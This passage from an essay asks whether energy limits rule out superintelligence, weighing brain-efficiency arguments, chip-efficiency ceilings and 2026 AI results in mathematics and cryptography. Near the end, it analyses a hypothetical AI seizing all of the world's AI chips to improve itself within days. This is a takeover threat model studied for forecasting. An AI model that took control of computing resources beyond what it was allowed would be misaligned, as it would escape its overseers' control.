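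Chip production has since grown enough to make such sites possible. Cannell estimated that NVIDIA made at most a few hundred thousand high-end chips a year, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in a single quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. Building one takes about two years.

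Chips are still scarcer than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could together perform 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second. That would match 1.5 million brains by the central estimate of *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, or 150,000 to 15 million by its full range. Most of these chips are already in use for other work, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every two and a half years.

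Davidson and colleagues estimated how far the number of AI chips could grow. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold and capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth would allow about five orders of magnitude more chips. Solar power in space could add another nine. They expect only about two orders of magnitude from making conventional chips more efficient. These estimates are physical ceilings that leave out money, land and politics, but they suggest much more room to build more chips than to build better conventional ones.

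### The case that energy rules out superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute, reach the opposite conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more power than any country has. They estimate the requirement with what they call the Erasi equation:

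E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power of one brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and f is how many times less efficient a computer is than a brain. G is the number of people the machine has to outthink. The last factor, s, is how far the machine has to surpass those people. The paper sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one this way would take 2.7 gigawatts and run about 30,000 times too slowly. Stiefel and Coggan multiply the difference in power by the difference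 in speed and get an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. Outthinking one person would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Outthinking all eight billion people would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2% of the Sun's output.

The calculation contains a fairly harmless error. It treats 2.7 gigawatts as 9 × 10⁸ times 12 watts, when it is 2.25 × 10⁸ times. Correcting this cuts the results to a quarter, which still leaves the smaller one at 200 times American capacity.

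A more serious problem is that the simulation does far more arithmetic than a brain could. Scaled up to a human brain running at normal speed, it would perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second. By the Landauer limit, a 12-watt brain can erase at most 4 × 10²¹ bits per second, or about one bit for every hundred of the simulation's operations. Unless the brain computes reversibly, which physicists consider very unlikely, most of the simulation's arithmetic describes details of the brain's chemistry and not anything the brain computes.

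Stiefel and Coggan expect this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy a brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation and that highly simplified neurons will not be enough. They allow that leaving out biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of a thousand. Even then, one superhuman mind would need about 80% of American generating capacity. They also regard their figure as a lower bound, since the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. But they assume, without showing, that thinking depends on these processes.

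Their equation is more useful with other values. The table keeps their 12 watts and factor of 3. The 500-fold penalty comes from the central estimates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and the last column is for a machine exactly as efficient as a brain.

| People to outthink | Stiefel and Coggan's penalty (2.7 × 10¹³) | 500-fold penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 18 kilowatts | 36 watts |
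| 50,000 | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ W | 900 megawatts | 1.8 megawatts |
| 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 144 terawatts | 290 gigawatts |

With a 500-fold efficiency penalty, a mind that outthinks one person could run on less power than a large house with every appliance on. Outthinking 50,000 people, roughly the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, would take one of today's largest data centres. Outthinking everyone alive would take seven times the world's current energy use, so Cannell may be right about the most powerful minds. These figures assume that thinking power grows in proportion to computation, but Stiefel and Coggan themselves say ten people working together do not produce exactly ten times as much as one.

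### Why AI need not simulate a brain

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar argument in 2015. He claimed that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the power a brain uses. Closing the gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

Sandberg replied to Krauss in 2016. Efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait for computers to match the brain's efficiency to about 63 years, but Sandberg objected mainly to the estimate that a computer equivalent to a brain would need 10 terawatts. With that much power, computers of the average efficiency then in use could perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. The estimate also fitted badly with existing computers, since graphics chips could transcribe speech fairly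 well on a few hundred watts. If Krauss were right, those chips had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity, but understanding speech is surely a larger share of what a brain does.

Sandberg pointed out that anyone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and then works out their energy can get any answer they want. Even for a single neuron, the number of operations varies widely between simulations. A standard model that tracks the flow of ions takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time, while a simplified one that produces similar firing patterns takes 13.

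He also argued that the energy a task needs depends on the level at which a machine carries it out. A person takes about an hour to add up a thousand numbers, because each step passes through perception, memory and attention, and each of those involves billions of neurons. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A computer can do the sum in about ten microseconds, which at 100 watts uses a thousandth of a joule. The chip is therefore about 70 million times as efficient as the brain at this task, even though it uses more energy for each basic operation. It would lose all of this advantage if it did the sum by simulating a person doing it.

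Nobody knows how much of human thought can be compressed in this way. Arithmetic is an extreme case because brains are badly suited to it, and a task such as recognising a face may leave much less to cut. Sandberg concluded that the brain proves only that a system as efficient as a brain can exist. Until people understand intelligence better, they can't use the brain's energy use to work out the minimum a thinking machine would need. This answers Krauss, and also Stiefel and Coggan, but it doesn't provide an estimate for a machine.

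### How far chips are from the limit in 2026

In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that chips were about 6.5 orders of magnitude below a Landauer ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They assumed that each operation erases about 10 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and they added a little for intermediate steps.

The same calculation for 2026 gives almost the same answer. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The ceiling is 4.3 million times higher, a gap of 6.6 orders of magnitude. The gap looks slightly wider than in 2025 because the new figure is for a whole site. If we count only the 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives for each chip, the gap is 6.5 to 6.6 orders of magnitude. It is also about 6.6 with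 4-bit numbers, and about 7 with 16-bit numbers.

No ordinary chip could close the whole gap, because an ordinary multiplier erases far more than ten bits per operation. If each of its roughly 300 gates erases one bit, the maximum efficiency drops to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule and the gap shrinks to 5.2 orders of magnitude.

Real transistors and wires lower the ceiling much further. Ho and colleagues, including Ege Erdil, who challenged Cannell's model of wires, estimated the highest efficiency that conventional chips could reach. They assumed that each operation on 4-bit numbers would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charge at least one short wire for each transistor. They also assumed that a reliable switch would use roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, and that the wires would run at between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Sampling at random from ranges like these gave a typical ceiling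 of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit operations and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations, which take about 16 times as much energy.

The H100 performed 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so conventional chips could still become about 200 times more efficient. That estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Three years later, NVIDIA's figures for a whole Rubin site leave about 180-fold for 16-bit numbers and 340-fold for 4-bit ones, so most of the possible improvement remains. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

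The estimate excludes reversible circuits, optical wires, analog computing and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might do better. Within those restrictions, it supports Cannell. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule is near the top of the range that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives for the cortex. If both estimates are right, conventional chips will end up about as efficient as brains. To surpass people, machines running on such chips will need more power, greater speed or better software.

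As chips get cheaper, energy could also become the main expense. Ho and colleagues note that a limit on FLOP per joule caps how much computation a given budget can buy, however cheap chips become. The energy to run an H100 cost only about a tenth of the chip's price, so chips would have to get much cheaper before this limit mattered.

### Superhuman results on inefficient chips

By 2026, AI systems had done some intellectual work that no human had managed, using chips millions of times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows.

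The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had tried and failed to prove it but had improved a longstanding result on a related problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

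Better chips can't explain the change from failure to success, because at 40% a year the efficiency of AI hardware would have risen by only about 10% between the two announcements. The difference must have come mostly from a better model, more computation, better human guidance or some mixture of these. We can't easily tell which, because Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points this out and suggests that the amount was probably large. Even a huge amount would support claim C, which is that power can make up for inefficiency.

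In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs.

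If electricity made up about a tenth of that price, as it did of the cost of running an H100, the attack used about 90,000 kilowatt-hours. That estimate is probably too high, because the price also covers Anthropic's other costs and any profit. A brain would take around 500 years to use that much energy. The brains of twenty reviewers working for two years would have used less than a tenth of it, even counting sleep. The machine may have been less energy-efficient than the experts, but it found what they had missed and cost less than many companies pay an engineer for a year.

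OpenAI's results show how this can work on a larger scale. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. A mathematician with that success rate would lose years of work, but a company with enough chips can try thousands of problems at once and keep the successes.

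This works best when the answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, and a cryptographer can test whether an attack breaks a cipher. Picking the best of a thousand business plans or peace proposals is much harder, so extra computation may help less with those. Yudkowsky, in the comment Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", which he says includes improving AI.

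Even a correct answer may lack the explanation people wanted. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the Riemann proof as unreadable to humans. A mathematician who proved the hypothesis in the usual way would also have explained why it is true.

Cannell made a related argument about AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go better than any human. He wrote that the rules of Go are so simple that a small, fast network can learn them completely, and that most of a brain's capacity is wasted on the game. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence about what it takes to beat a brain at everything. Mathematics is far richer than Go, but it also has exact rules and reliable scores. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, about an AI result on the equations of fluid flow, quotes a comparison with Deep Blue's victory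 over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude can write, program and answer questions about most subjects, so Claude's success in mathematics is better evidence about general thinking than Deep Blue's success in chess was.

Even so, Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are not yet general enough to count as early superhuman minds. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, from early 2026, points out that the largest supercomputer uses over a million times the power of a brain and does not approach human intelligence. It cites driving to work as a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. The power comparison proves little by itself, since most supercomputers run weather models and physics simulations. But machines' abilities are uneven, so the results of 2026 establish claim C only for particular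 kinds of work.

Some of the remaining weaknesses may depend on efficiency. Cannell told Byrnes that energy efficiency is extremely important for robots, which must carry their own power supply. A two-kilowatt-hour battery, about the size a human-shaped robot can carry, would run a 20-kilowatt mind for six minutes. A robot could leave most of its thinking to a data centre, as Byrnes's remote-controlled robots do, but it would then depend on a fast and reliable connection. These constraints affect physical work much more than intellectual work.

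### Whether a near-optimal brain means slow progress

Cannell infers from the brain's efficiency that AI will not improve very rapidly once it passes the human level. He is arguing against a particular prediction of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI slightly smarter than people improves itself by many orders of magnitude within days or hours. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he treats an AI's intelligence, I, as limited by both energy and money:

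I = the smaller of (I/FLOP × FLOP/J × J) and (I/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $)

A sudden jump in intelligence would need a sudden jump in at least one of these factors. Cannell thinks software (I/FLOP) is unlikely to provide it, because evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and arrived at neural networks. In the prize thread, he added that evolution had as long to improve the brain's learning methods as its hardware, so evidence that it did well with one is also evidence for the other. Hardware efficiency (FLOP/J) can improve little beyond the brain's level, and new chips take months or years to design and make. The remaining route to a sudden jump is acquiring more chips.

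He then calculated how far an AI could get in a week if it seized every high-end AI chip in the world. In 2023 there were fewer than a million, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the last. If the human level takes 10²⁶, the next takes 10²⁷, which is slightly more than the chips could do in a week. If the human level takes 10²⁴, he thought the AI might rise three levels, but by the same arithmetic it would rise only two, because the third would also take 10²⁷.

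The growing supply of chips has removed most of this limit. The largest data centre now has more computing capacity than Cannell assumed for the whole world. The 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 could together perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, enough for an AI that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train to reach the next level in 18 hours and the one after that about eight days later. No AI is likely to control every chip, and Cannell estimated that only a tenth were available to rent. He also expected the supply to grow, and argued that each year of steady progress leaves people with better AI of their own, which makes it harder for any one system to get far ahead. But his calculation shows that the limit comes from the number of chips, not the brain's efficiency.

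Several of Cannell's critics made a similar argument at the time. One commenter in the prize thread accepted all the technical claims about brains and computers in his summary, but found them "not-at-all sufficient" to support his conclusions about rapid improvement. Habryka argued that better hardware efficiency is only one of many ways to make AI much smarter, along with bigger data centres and faster clock speeds. He wrote that the real bottlenecks were algorithms and chip production, and that neither was close to being limited by energy.

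In a long exchange with Cannell, a commenter asked why an AI could not spend more on materials and power. Cannell answered that it could, up to a point. By the end, the commenter accepted a narrower claim, that anyone who predicts an AI will suddenly improve itself by more than two orders of magnitude on the hardware it was trained on must first answer Cannell's objections. This fairly describes what his argument achieves. It makes an intelligence explosion lasting hours or days less likely unless software can improve enormously. It has much less force against rapid progress over several years, which is enough time to build new data centres and design new chips.

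Cannell's broader inference also depends on when machines reach the human level. If they did so only once chips had become as efficient as brains, conventional hardware would have almost no room left to improve, and progress would slow as he expects. But a machine that reaches the human level on chips 500 times less efficient than a brain still has most of that improvement ahead of it. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could become about 200 times as efficient without any new kind of hardware. The machine's owners could also keep adding chips meanwhile. AI's work in mathematics and cryptography in 2026 suggests that, at least in its strongest subjects, AI is reaching the human level before chips match the brain's efficiency.
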